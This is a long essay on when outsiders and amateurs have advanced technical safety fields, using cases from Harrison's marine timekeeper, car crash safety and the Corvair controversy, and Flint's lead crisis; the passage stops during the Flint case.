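# When outsiders and amateurs have advanced technical safety fields, and when they have not

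## Outsiders, amateurs and what it means to advance safety

Technical safety fields are the specialties that try to keep machines, medicines, chemicals and software from hurting people. Engineers at manufacturers, inspectors at agencies and researchers at universities do most of the work, but outsiders have done some of it. An outsider is someone who contributes to a safety field without a recognised position in it or official access to the system in question. An amateur is an outsider who also lacks formal training in the field. Outsiders have spotted dangers that specialists missed, but they have also raised false alarms. It would be useful to know when their criticism makes a technology safer.

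Famous examples suggest that outsiders and amateurs can do important work. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur*, an essay on outsiders in science, begins with a draper who first observed bacteria, a musician who discovered Uranus and a clockmaker who solved the problem of longitude. The clockmaker, John Harrison, solved a safety problem, because eighteenth-century crews had no reliable way to tell how far east or west they were. Harrison was a carpenter who taught himself clockmaking, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* Returning from Lisbon in 1736 with his first marine timekeeper, he correctly told the ship's officers that they had mistaken one English headland for another. The ship was 60 miles off course.

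Harrison was one of many people with a scheme. Parliament had offered up to £20,000 for a solution in 1714, and the commissioners who judged the entries, the Board of Longitude, kept receiving letters until 1828. One volume of Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* holds letters from 55 correspondents on perpetual motion and on squaring the circle, a geometrical construction now known to be impossible. Harrison's success is not enough evidence that persistence makes an outsider succeed. He spent 19 years on his third timekeeper, but a Lieutenant Price also persisted, sending the Board nine letters between 1797 and 1826, many with diagrams of his perpetual motion machine.

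The mistake here is selection on the outcome, or drawing lessons only from cases picked because they succeeded. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from political science. Scholars had looked at five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five governments repressed labour, and inferred that this helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression appeared to account for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the wider set of developing countries the figure was 7 percent, and the slope was slightly negative. A two-variable comparison cannot refute the theory, and Geddes did not say that it did, but the five successes could not support the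 theory either.

### Three ways of being outside

The word "outsider" covers very different people. Works in Progress includes anyone who comes from another discipline, works outside established institutions or is too young to belong to a field's senior ranks. This definition is so wide that it includes Werner Heisenberg, a physicist who developed the uncertainty principle at 25, which makes successes easy to find.

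In safety work, it helps to distinguish between having a job in the field, having a credential, and having access to the system. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, had some scientific training but no position at a research institution. When fallout from the Chernobyl reactor reached the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, in 1986, the sheep farmers there had no jobs or credentials in radiation science, but they had better access to the sheep and the land than any government scientist.

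A whistleblower is an insider who bypasses the normal chain of command to report a hazard, inside or outside the organisation. Whistleblowers have the job, the access and often the credentials, but not permission to speak. They are a useful comparison with outsiders because when an organisation dismisses a warning from one of its own engineers, nobody can attribute the dismissal to the engineer's ignorance of the system.

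Study can at least partly make up for a missing credential, but it does much less to make up for missing access. Someone who cannot obtain the design files, the accident records or the device itself may reason well and still have no way to check their conclusions.

### Expertise without a certificate

*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2002), provides the most widely used vocabulary for discussing how much an outsider needs to know. They began with their own field, where a sociologist who sets out to study a group of physicists starts with no expertise. After long exposure, the sociologist may acquire interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting technical conversation with the physicists. Few fieldworkers go on to acquire contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the physics itself. Harry Collins is the standard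 example of interactional expertise. A book review in American Scientist describes him as able to pass for an expert in conversation about gravitational waves but unable to do the experiments or the mathematics.

People can also have contributory expertise without interactional expertise. Drawing on fieldwork by the sociologist Brian Wynne, Collins and Evans argue that this was true of the Cumbrian farmers. The farmers had kept sheep for decades beside the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant, and they knew how the animals grazed and how rainwater moved across the hills. But they lacked the language of the ministry's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans add that only one side needs interactional expertise for two bodies of knowledge to combine. The scientists could have learned to understand the farmers, or an intermediary could have translated. The third option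 is for outsiders to learn the scientists' language, as American AIDS activists did.

Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms. They speak instead of "experience-based experts", who form small specialist groups and are not the public at large. They also distinguish expertise from having a stake. Suppose a group of London financiers had bought the farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have owned the sheep and had every right to be consulted about their property, but known nothing useful about the hills.

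Two public tests in 1984 show the limits of outsiders' judgement. In England, the state electricity board crashed a train into a flask of the type that carried spent nuclear fuel, and the flask survived. In California, two federal agencies crashed an airliner fuelled with a kerosene designed to reduce fires, and the airliner burned. Television viewers could draw an obvious conclusion from each test, but specialists disputed both conclusions. The English organisers had removed the track beyond the point of impact and the wheels from the flask's wagon, and leaving either in place could have made the crash worse. The airliner hit harder than planned when a steel pylon entered an engine, and much of its fuel never burned. Collins and Evans conclude that fewer people should have judged these tests, though they would have kept expert representatives of environmental and safety groups among the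 judges. They apply the same limit to scientists who comment outside their own specialty, whom they count as members of the public.

Critics told Collins and Evans that people can identify the real experts only after a dispute is over. The two replied that officials have to decide before then and so need a way to recognise expertise in advance, for which they proposed relevant experience. But astrologers have plenty of experience too, and Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about how to choose which fields count. This gap matters a good deal for safety. Some cranks are very experienced, so the scheme gives a regulator little help against crankery, the persistent advocacy of a technical claim that ignores or explains away the evidence against it.

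### What counts as a contribution, and as success

Outsiders can contribute in three ways: by noticing a hazard, by explaining or fixing it, and by forcing others to act. Noticing a hazard often takes little more than being in the right place for long enough. Fixing it requires contributory expertise, which Harrison had by the time he built his timekeepers. Forcing others to act depends on publicity, law and timing, which campaigners such as Ralph Nader, the American critic of car makers, used. Carson's timing was good because her readers remembered two recent alarms, a false one about cranberries treated with weedkiller and a true one about the drug thalidomide, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University.

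"Success" needs the same care, because it has three levels: an outsider's claim is true, practice changes because of it (uptake), and harm falls as a result. In 1765 the Board confirmed that Harrison's fourth timekeeper, H4, had met the strictest limits of the 1714 Act on a voyage to Barbados. Wider uptake came only around the start of the 1800s, because marine chronometers were very expensive until later makers simplified them. Showing that harm fell would require comparing shipwrecks before and after chronometers came into use, and separating their effect from that of better charts and rival methods. Most stories about outsiders cover only the first or second level.

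Truth and uptake together give four possible outcomes.

| | Practice changed | Practice did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim true** | Harrison's timekeeper, after a long delay | The Cumbrian farmers' knowledge of their hills, largely unused |
| **Claim false** | The 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu in the United States | The perpetual motion machines |

People mostly remember the true claims that changed practice, in the top left corner, because these leave behind a hero and a working device. Historians record a true warning that everyone ignored if a disaster follows and somebody finds the memo. Errors that changed practice are harder to see, because when a feared harm doesn't happen, people can credit the precaution. False claims that nobody acted on usually vanish, but the Board's letters survive because its secretaries filed them, perhaps out of a growing sense of responsibility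 for public money.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that various authors had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and there was later at least high confidence that the risk was not real. Four cases met this definition: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and another third remained unsettled. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that an earlier study of the same cases used criteria that labelled highly uncertain risks as "real", which could by itself explain why it found so few false alarms. The objection is serious, and four is better read as a minimum than as an estimate.

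The swine flu case also shows that people with credentials can raise false alarms. Government specialists at the US Center for Disease Control pressed for mass vaccination after an outbreak among soldiers at one army base. The campaign vaccinated 40 million people and caused some deaths, but the epidemic never came.

Mazur's sample is more even-handed. He took 31 public controversies over health and technology from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had listed without regard to who proved right, and judged the warnings with decades of hindsight. Eighteen were valid and 13 were not. Warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than those from citizen groups or government agencies. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was valid. Judging warnings by their source would have counted against Carson, though,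 and the sample omits warnings that never became public controversies.

### The cost of checking

Some true claims from outsiders change practice and others do not. One possible explanation is how much time, money and access a competent sceptic needs to check them. If this is right, outsiders should do best where a sceptic can check a claim quickly, and worst where checking takes years or needs data that only the criticised party holds.

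Harrison fits reasonably well. Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal, felt unable to judge Harrison's work and sent him to a clockmaker. But the Board could test the timekeeper without trusting Harrison or understanding the mechanism. It could send the timekeeper to Barbados by ship, have astronomers determine the island's longitude by other means, and compare the results.

Perpetual motion proposals were a burden to review because each design needed its own refutation and more kept coming. Thomas Hurd, one of the Board of Longitude's secretaries, replied that the subject had nothing to do with longitude, without addressing whether the machines worked. The Paris Academy of Sciences had gone further in 1775, when it resolved to stop examining perpetual motion machines and solutions to squaring the circle. The mathematician Ernest William Hobson attributed the ban to a need to protect officials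 from wasting time and energy. The American patent office instead puts the burden of proof on the claimant. Under the USPTO's *608.03 Models, Exhibits, Specimens* (2012), examiners do not ordinarily ask for a model to show that a device works, except in cases of perpetual motion.

A reader who uses shortcuts like these to discard a whole category will also discard any exception in it. *The Banning of Circle Squaring by the French Royal Academy* (Jacob, 2005) asks whether the Paris decision was authoritarian for an Enlightenment body. The Academy was right about the circle, but it acted a century before anyone proved the construction impossible. The Board's rejected proposals are also less clear-cut than they look. *A Practical Institution Weighed Down by Impractical Proposals?* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) traces the labels of impracticality largely to a later Astronomer Royal, George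 Airy, who began reorganising the Board's papers in the 1840s. At the time, the Board distinguished proposals it thought unsound from those it thought outside its scope. According to Cambridge Digital Library, several people who proposed "impracticable" schemes also appear among the "sensible" ones. The Board sometimes held a trial where one was feasible. In 1824 it arranged to test at sea a shoulder-mounted frame for steadying a telescope, which proved unsteady in strong winds, according to Royal Museums Greenwich.

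There is evidence that the effort of checking a claim cannot be the whole explanation. Listening to the Cumbrian farmers would have taken the ministry's scientists very little effort, and they were still reluctant to do it. After Harrison passed his test, the Board required him to explain the mechanism, and other makers to show that they could copy it, before it would pay in full. The Board had a reason to ask for this, because the navy needed more than one working clock. Professional pride, money and the claimant's ability to speak the specialists' language are rival explanations. The 1984 crashes add a complication, because a check can look easy and conclusive to people who lack the expertise to interpret the result.

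Different kinds of evidence answer different questions about outsiders. Case histories can show how an outsider's claim led to a changed design, or where it stalled. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, reply to warnings like Geddes's against choosing cases by their outcome that the choice often involves a trade-off between research goals, and a case chosen this way can still suggest an explanation worth testing. It cannot show how often outsiders are right. Estimating that requires a reporting channel that logs every submission, including the bad ones, so that one can calculate the confirmed rate, the share of submissions that prove to be real problems of the kind claimed. Those records omit people who never submitted a report. Statistics on whistleblowers can show how common retaliation is and how often insiders' reports lead to action, provided the sample is not limited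 to people whose cases reached a court or a newspaper. Contests and forecasting tournaments are the closest to experiments because outsiders and specialists answer the same questions and are scored the same way. But organisers can score only questions with checkable answers, so contests reveal least about the claims that are hardest to check.

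## Case histories: car safety campaigners and independent engineers

Outsiders supplied much of the research and political pressure that changed American car safety. Until the 1960s, traffic police, driving instructors and associations such as the National Safety Council were responsible for road safety. According to Albaum's *Safety Sells* (2005), they shared the belief that drivers caused almost every accident and that manufacturers already built cars as safe as they could. Albaum does not claim to be neutral. He was an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a leading supporter of airbags, backed his study.

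### How to survive a crash

Hugh DeHaven was training in Canada as a pilot for the Royal Flying Corps in 1917 when his plane collided with another in mid-air. He was the only survivor and had serious injuries to his abdomen and legs. After examining the wreckage, he blamed the worst of them on the heavy pointed buckle of his safety belt. *Safety in accidents* (Gangloff, 2013) traces his life's work to his stay in hospital, where he became convinced that better engineering would have spared him those injuries. The usual view in 1917, according to *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)* (Ramsey, 2015), was that surviving an air crash was a matter of luck. DeHaven spent the rest of his service collecting the bodies of other airmen, and he kept seeing injuries that he thought engineers could have prevented.

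Biographers disagree about Hugh DeHaven's training. Flight Safety Foundation's *Hugh DeHaven* lists a 1915 degree in mechanical engineering from Cornell University. Ramsey writes that he completed three years of a four-year course, studying at Cornell and Columbia, and felt too old to return after the war. Ramsey's account is more specific, but the question remains unsettled. Either way, he had studied engineering, not medicine, and he earned his living as an inventor from 1920 to 1933.

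In 1935 he saw a car crash that badly injured the driver's face, and he took up the question again. He dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet and studied patients at Bellevue Hospital in New York who had hurt their heads in falls. He also collected newspaper reports of people who had survived falls from great heights, and calculated the forces on the body in eight of these cases.

If air resistance is negligible and a falling person slows evenly on landing, the average deceleration in multiples of gravity (g) is the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance. Someone who falls 100 feet and stops within 6 inches of soft earth experiences about 200 g. On a surface that gives by only half an inch, the figure is 2,400 g. A designer who doubles the stopping distance halves the average force. In *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*, Nader describes one of DeHaven's cases, a worker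 who fell from a 175-foot smokestack onto loose rubble and was back at work after a day in hospital.

DeHaven published his study of falls in the journal War Medicine in 1942. He concluded that the body can briefly withstand about 200 g when the force acts across it rather than along its length, and that better structures could therefore reduce injuries in both aircraft and cars. He had chosen his eight cases because the people in them survived, which is selection on the outcome. This did little harm because he was claiming only that a human body can survive such forces, and a single survivor shows this if the calculation is right. He needed records of ordinary crashes to learn how often people survive such forces and which parts of a vehicle cause the most deaths, since the eight falls could not show either.

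DeHaven needed help from insiders to get those records. He had pestered aviation officials throughout the 1930s, and according to Nader, those at the Department of Commerce eventually took him seriously but gave him no money. In 1941 he won over Jerome Lederer, who directed the safety bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board and could supply accident data. Eugene DuBois, the head of physiology at Cornell's medical school, also supported him, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. From 1942 to 1954 DeHaven directed the Crash Injury Research project at Cornell, which gave the outsider a budget and access. New York's chief medical examiner had objected that no two humans are alike and that nobody could generalise from one person's injuries to another's. The Cornell project dealt with this objection by having investigators report every crash in a standard form, so that researchers could code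 and compare many crashes.

Cornell then helped the Indiana State Police collect the same kind of data on cars. A 1952 report linked most fatal rural crashes to people being thrown from the vehicle. Among those who stayed inside, most deaths came from hitting the doors, the steering assembly or the windshield. DeHaven told the Society of Automotive Engineers that year that driving without belts or padding was like "shipping fragile valuable objects loose inside a container". In 1954 the first report from Cornell's new automotive project linked deaths to doors that burst open, and manufacturers began to install safer latches without a law or a public campaign.

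Other recommendations made less progress. In 1955 the American College of Surgeons asked manufacturers for doors and seats that would stay in place in a crash, padded interiors, and belts able to withstand at least 20 g. Ford made safety the theme of its 1956 advertising, with belts and padded dashboards as options. According to Albaum, buyers wanted far more belts than Ford had planned for, but Chevrolet outsold Ford early in the model year and many people in the industry concluded that "safety does not sell". Some Ford executives thought sales would have been worse without the campaign. Nobody could tell from one model year who was right, because Ford could not also sell the same cars without the advertisements. Frank Crandell, the chief engineer of the insurer Liberty Mutual, built two prototypes meant to protect people in crashes at 40 to 50 miles per hour, but manufacturers ignored or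 mocked them.

This episode fits poorly with the idea that outsiders fail when their claims are hard to check. Manufacturers had the means to check DeHaven's findings. The three largest had all helped design the crash reports, Ford and Chrysler were helping to fund the research by 1955, and General Motors joined them in 1957. They were slow to act mainly because they believed customers would not pay for safety.

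### From research to law

Ralph Nader discovered little of the science that he made famous. He read DeHaven's article as a law student in the mid-1950s, and in his third year at Harvard he wrote a long paper on car design and legal liability. He had no engineering credential and no access to a manufacturer's files, so he relied on published research and informants. In his foreword to Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Safer Vehicles and Highways* (2021), a report from an organisation he founded, Nader describes searching medical school publications and Patent Office files. He also found retired company engineers who could tell him what their former employers knew but were not disclosing.

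He also drew on William Haddon, a public health doctor in New York State who studied car injuries the way an epidemiologist studies disease. Haddon and his colleague James Goddard wrote about the "second collision", when the occupant strikes the inside of the car. They argued that officials should favour measures that work without the public's continued cooperation, such as an energy-absorbing steering column. Car makers could therefore reduce deaths without first making people drive better.

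Nader had political access before he was famous. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an assistant secretary of labor who had written about Haddon's work, hired him as a consultant on highway safety in 1964 and 1965. Senator Abraham Ribicoff's subcommittee opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, eight months before Nader's book came out. The subcommittee's staff found that he knew the subject unusually well and took him on as an unpaid adviser, according to The Pop History Dig. At a session that July, Senator Robert Kennedy asked the heads of General Motors how much the company had spent on safety research the year before. They first said $1.2 million, against profits of $1.7 billion. The company later revised the research figure to $193 million.

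*Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared on 30 November 1965. Nader opened it with an attack on the Chevrolet Corvair, a small rear-engined car, and devoted a later chapter to the second collision and the work of DeHaven and Cornell. The book sold modestly at first, according to *How Ralph Nader Changed Car Safety in America* (Daugherty, 2026). Reporters then learned that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. The company said it wanted to know whether he had an interest in the lawsuits over the Corvair, but the detectives also asked about his private life, his politics and his attitude to Jews. In March 1966 the company's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader in front of Ribicoff's subcommittee, and coverage on the evening news made Nader a national figure. General Motors paid him $425,000 in 1970 to settle his privacy lawsuit, without admitting guilt.

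President Lyndon Johnson had proposed a weaker law that same March, which would have let the government set standards only if, after two years, it found existing ones inadequate. Ribicoff and Senator Warren Magnuson wanted compulsory standards from the start. The manufacturers offered to write voluntary standards in exchange for an exemption from antitrust law, but they soon accepted federal rules. Albaum judges that the detective scandal had undercut their position. Nader became the main adviser to the supporters of regulation. Both houses rejected the criminal penalties he wanted but passed the bill unanimously.

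The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law on 9 September 1966. It required the government to set safety standards for new vehicles and manufacturers to tell buyers and dealers about safety defects. The standards had to specify how well a car must perform and leave the design to the manufacturer. Haddon became the first head of the new safety agency, making him the second critic of the old approach to join the government.

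It is hard to say how much of this was Nader's doing. Annual road deaths had risen from 38,000 in 1960 to 53,000 in 1966. In a Gallup poll of April 1965, 55 percent of Americans already wanted a law requiring seat belts in new cars, and only 15 percent were against it. Congress might well have passed a law without him. But the law's strength owes a good deal to a blunder by General Motors, and other campaigners cannot plan for their opponents to make such a mistake.

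A 1970s article in Washington Monthly argued that the public had understood Nader's picture of a Corvair spinning out of control more easily than the idea that people should be able to survive most collisions. For three generations, people had seen crashes at 20 or 30 miles per hour kill, and they assumed that was how crashes were. The Corvair was therefore the most persuasive part of Nader's case, and also the part that the government later tested.

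### The Corvair on the test track

In September 1970 Nader wrote to the secretary of transportation, John Volpe, that General Motors had hidden company tests and films from 1962 and 1963 showing the early Corvair to be dangerously unstable. He wanted the government to act on the roughly 600,000 he believed were still on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated for almost two years and published its findings in July 1972 as *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability*.

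The dispute was about how the Corvair behaved in a hard turn. If the driver holds the steering wheel still while the sideways force grows, an understeering car drifts towards the outside of the bend and an oversteering car turns in more tightly. Most American cars understeered, and drivers were used to it. NHTSA found that the early Corvair also understeered up to about 0.4 g of sideways acceleration, changed to oversteer between 0.4 and 0.5 g, and went out of control above 0.6 g. General Motors' research suggested that drivers who meet an unexpected obstacle will not attempt a turn above about 0.3 g, so NHTSA reasoned that few would reach the point where the car began to oversteer. A driver forced beyond that point would typically lock the brakes, after which any car is uncontrollable. The limits for rival cars, such as 0.57 g for a 1960 Ford Falcon, came from a table that General Motors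 had prepared for a hearing in Michigan. However, an expert witness for people suing the company agreed with the 0.6 g figure for the Corvair.

NHTSA also ran its own tests in Texas in the spring and summer of 1971. It compared a 1963 Corvair with a 1962 Falcon, a 1960 Valiant, a 1962 Volkswagen, a 1963 Renault and a redesigned 1967 Corvair. Because nobody could measure a driver's reactions well, the engineers gave each car set steering and braking inputs and recorded how it moved. There were five manoeuvres:

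- braking during a steady turn at 30 miles per hour;
- a steady turn over a series of bumps;
- a sudden turn of the wheel from a straight path;
- a sharp reversal of the steering in the middle of a turn; and
- a violent swerve followed by locked brakes, performed by an automatic controller at up to 60 miles per hour.

Each car had outriggers, side supports that touched the ground if the car was about to roll over. The Corvair's outriggers never touched the ground, while the Volkswagen's touched repeatedly in the steering reversals and the violent swerve. The Renault's touched twice in the sudden turn, though the engineers could not repeat this. On many other measurements, the Corvair fell between the two American compacts and the two European cars. NHTSA concluded that the Corvair handled no worse than some other American and foreign cars of its time.

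That is a modest standard, given that one of the contemporary vehicles kept tipping onto its outriggers. NHTSA had little else to judge by, since there was no federal standard for handling and, as the agency acknowledged, nobody had validated its tests or matched them to real driving.

Accident records from the automotive research project DeHaven had founded at Cornell provided a separate check. The figures below give the percentage of accidents in which rolling over caused the main damage to the car. At least 80 percent of the Corvairs were 1963 models or earlier.

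| | Utah study, adjusted for driver's age | Utah study, adjusted for speed | Second study, adjusted for driver's age (rollovers without an earlier collision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | 21.4 (with Renault) | 20.2 (with Renault) | 28.0 |
| Renault | 21.4 (with Volkswagen) | 20.2 (with Volkswagen) | 38.6 |
| Corvair | 9.1 | 9.5 | 14.8 |
| Other light American cars | 9.2 | 11.8 | 10.9 |

The Corvair did much better than the imports in both studies, but the results conflict on how it compared with other light American cars. The Utah study, which had only about 200 Corvairs, showed no disadvantage, while in the second study the Corvair's rate was about a third higher. NHTSA described this difference as slight and called the rates comparable overall. In data from North Carolina, how often Corvairs ran off the road also shifted in the model years when Chevrolet had changed the car. NHTSA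 found the connection logical but gave it little weight, because two other models had similar shifts that nobody could explain.

Nader's own technical evidence held up poorly when NHTSA examined it. He had asked three engineers to analyse two General Motors test reports, and two of the engineers described the car in one run as representative of 1963 production. NHTSA replied that this car had already rolled over ten times, had no windshield or rear seat, and had a raised centre of gravity. Nader also publicised an analysis by Harley Copp, a Ford executive, of a company film in which a Corvair left the track while a Falcon did not. Copp put the speed at 30 miles per hour and the sideways force at 0.4 g. NHTSA's engineers obtained the film from Ford, timed it frame by frame, and got about 35 miles per hour and 0.52 g. They also saw the Corvair's driver turn the wheel further into the bend,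 for no apparent reason, just as the car passed the camera.

The regulator handled outside scrutiny less well. It accepted most of the suggestions that Nader's associate Gary Sellers made about test procedure, and it posted guards day and night to prevent tampering, but it refused a request for independent observers. It convened three outside engineers only after the track work had finished. They judged the investigation "adequate in scope and depth", according to Corvair Society of America's *Unsafe at Any Speed?*, an owners' club page. Because they had not seen the original tests, they could not vouch for how those tests were run, though they could review the data and ask for more.

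Nader called the report "a shoddy, internally contradictory whitewash", according to The New York Times, as quoted by History. He objected that the government had tested only a 1963 car, which he said differed significantly from the 1960 to 1962 models. The government replied that the first significant changes came in 1964.

A more interesting objection came much later from a car history website. Ate Up With Motor's *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair* begins by noting that respected racing drivers had complained about the car long before Nader, yet the government's tests did not reproduce what they described. One of them, the journalist Jerry Titus, had studied the problem in 1960. The Corvair's rear wheels hung on swinging half-axles, and the wheels leaned outwards at the top when only the driver was aboard. Titus concluded that in a fast turn the outer half-axle acted as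 a lever that lifted the back of the car, so the tyre suddenly lost its grip. He cured this by putting sandbags behind the driver's seat, which lowered the car and brought the wheels closer to upright.

Sellers had asked for the cars to be tested "also" with a full load, but NHTSA tested every car only at its maximum recommended weight. If Titus was right, this probably removed the fault before testing began, apparently without anyone intending it. The argument is an inference from factory specifications and Titus's experiments, so it does not prove that the Corvair was unusually dangerous, but it does mean that the 1972 tests are poor evidence about a Corvair with one person in it. Ate Up With Motor also notes that the 1963 car had stiffer rear springs than the 1960 model, which partly supports Nader's complaint about model years.

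The Corvair was therefore a weaker example than Nader claimed, but a better one than his critics usually allow. A federal agency took nearly two years to check his claims about the car and left an important question open. By the time it finished, General Motors had stopped making the Corvair and the Act was almost six years old. The law did not depend on the answer, because the case for padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns rested on the second collision, when occupants hit the inside of the car, which happens in every make.

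### Counting the lives saved

The newest official estimate, from NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, is that federal vehicle standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019, though the agency is assessing its own rules. A technical report for NHTSA by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) compares the costs and benefits of the standards over the same 52 years. NHTSA has evaluated individual safety technologies since 1975, using the crash records of vehicles that have them.

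Nader's organisation claims in the subtitle of *Safer Vehicles and Highways* that 4.2 million American lives have been saved since 1966, nearly five times the official number. In the foreword Nader credits lawsuits and safer roads as well as vehicle standards, so the larger figure probably covers more causes. The raw totals don't show how much each cause contributed either. Annual deaths fell from more than 52,000 in 1970 to about 36,000 in 2019, and the death rate fell to a quarter of its earlier level, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety*.

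Even an accurate estimate of the lives saved by the standards would overstate what Nader's campaign achieved. Manufacturers had already made front lap belts standard in 1964, under pressure from a New York State law. Daugherty concedes that other features might eventually have become standard too, and cites a biographer of Nader who believes the campaign brought them in sooner. The campaign should be credited with how much sooner they arrived, but nobody has a good way to estimate the number of years.

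The economist Sam Peltzman doubted that car safety rules had any benefit. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that drivers take more risks when rules make crashes less harmful. He used earlier trends to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, and compared this with the actual rate. He told Chicago Booth Review (*Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt*, 2016) that his research assistant could not find any benefit. By his account, the safer cars protected their occupants, but more accidents happened and more people outside the cars died.

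Peltzman was also an outsider to traffic safety, with a credential in another field. His claim was easy to check because it rested on published statistics, and other researchers soon did so. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that some of his variables were arbitrary, that he had left out important factors, and that his equations were unstable when the critics rebuilt them. If small changes to an equation alter its predictions, it is a poor guide to how many people would have died without the rules. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several other studies in which belts and the new designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths.

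Later researchers kept part of Peltzman's theory but rejected his main result. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no extra risk-taking. Seat belts are also unlikely to have made many drivers more reckless, because surveys that Washington Monthly cited in the 1970s found that 15 percent of drivers or fewer wore them. Padding and steering columns protected everyone automatically, so they could still have had the effect that Peltzman described. On this evidence, drivers may have offset a small part of the safety gain by taking more risks.

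Another criticism is that the campaigners were too successful. IRE (2022), an association of investigative journalists, summarises a New Yorker article which argues that the American emphasis on survivable crashes drew attention away from drivers, while the country's safety record worsened relative to Europe and Australia. Even if this is right, the standards may still have saved many lives. Haddon's principle was a reason to start with the car, but not to neglect other measures.

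### Watching for defects

The 1966 Act also gave outsiders a continuing role by putting defects on the public record. Nader and the Consumers Union founded the Center for Auto Safety in 1970, and it has been independent of both since 1972. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, described the Center as a major critic of NHTSA and a frequent user of the agency's data. The Center gave the public free information on particular defects and sold fuller lists of complaints to reporters and lawyers. Between 1967 and 1989, manufacturers recalled about 140 million vehicles for safety defects.

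This arrangement makes problems easier to notice, but it has not made detection quick. Manufacturers recalled more than 60 million vehicles in 2014, twice the previous record, according to Fortune's *A radical look at auto safety* (2015). General Motors spent $4.1 billion recalling nearly 27 million of them. Faulty ignition switches, unintended acceleration and exploding airbags had all become scandals, and critics accused manufacturers and regulators of being slow to see the patterns. Outsiders can learn from a list of complaints that a model keeps failing in the same way, but to find out why, they usually need the part itself, the software or the manufacturer's drawings, and they may need a court order to see those.

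## Case histories: residents who measured hazards where they lived

Residents near a hazard have easier access to evidence than car safety campaigners did. They can collect water from their own taps without a court order or a manufacturer's permission, though they still need a laboratory to analyse it and an agency willing to accept the result. In Flint, Michigan, residents and university engineers showed in 2015 that the city's water contained too much lead, and the state conceded about two months after they began sampling. Residents who suspect that pollution is causing cancer in their town have succeeded far less often, mainly because their claim is much harder to prove.

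### Lead in Flint's water

Flint had bought treated Lake Huron water from Detroit for more than 45 years. In April 2014, an emergency manager appointed by the governor switched the city to the Flint River to save money. Detroit's utility added orthophosphate, which helps a protective mineral layer form inside pipes and keeps lead out of the water. Flint's plant added no corrosion inhibitor, and the river water was more corrosive. The old layer broke up and carried lead to people's taps, as Pieper, Martin and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis*.

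The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) received its first complaint from a Flint resident about the water in May 2014. It had received 87, including 30 about lead, by the time it issued an emergency order in January 2016, according to WTKR's *Watchdog says lack of EPA oversight helped cause 'catastrophic' Flint water crisis* (2018). The EPA's regional office had no system for cataloguing complaints about water, whereas car owners' complaints about defects went on a public list. Some of the water complaints languished for more than a year, according to Route Fifty's *Delayed EPA Response to Water Crisis Increased Health Risks to Flint Residents* (2018).

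LeeAnne Walters was one of the residents who complained. The city tested her water and found 104 parts per billion of lead, about seven times the level at which a utility may have to act. The 104 figure comes from *Lead Astray*, an investigation by the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group that also supported the residents' campaign. Walters reached Miguel Del Toral, a water expert at the EPA's regional office. He inspected her house to rule out its plumbing as the source, and helped put her in touch with Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech who had uncovered lead in Washington's water in the early 2000s. Intensive sampling at the house in April 2015 found between 217 and 13,200 parts per billion of lead; water counts as hazardous waste at 5,000.

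Del Toral wrote an internal memo warning that the whole city might be at risk, and the ACLU revealed its contents in July. Brad Wurfel, the spokesman for the state's environmental department, called the Walters home an outlier and told people in Flint that they could "relax". The house was exceptional, since nobody found another with a reading close to its highest, but a single house could not show what was happening in the rest of the city.

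### Three hundred sampling kits

In August 2015 the Virginia Tech team prepared 300 sampling kits. A group of residents led by Walters handed them out across the city and delivered them to people without transport. Each household used no water for at least six hours and then filled three bottles: one immediately, one after running the water for 45 seconds, and one after two more minutes. The laboratory checked its instruments with blank samples and samples of known concentration after every 10 to 15 bottles. Residents returned 277 kits, and the team kept 268 after excluding homes not on Flint's water system.

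The federal rule on lead sets a limit for the water system as a whole. The 90th percentile of first-bottle samples from high-risk homes (the value that nine homes in ten do not exceed) must be 15 micrograms per litre or lower. In the volunteers' homes, the 90th percentile was 26.8. When only 252 kits were back, the team had already announced in Flint Water Study's *Our sampling of 252 homes demonstrates a high lead in water risk* (2015) that Flint should be failing the rule.

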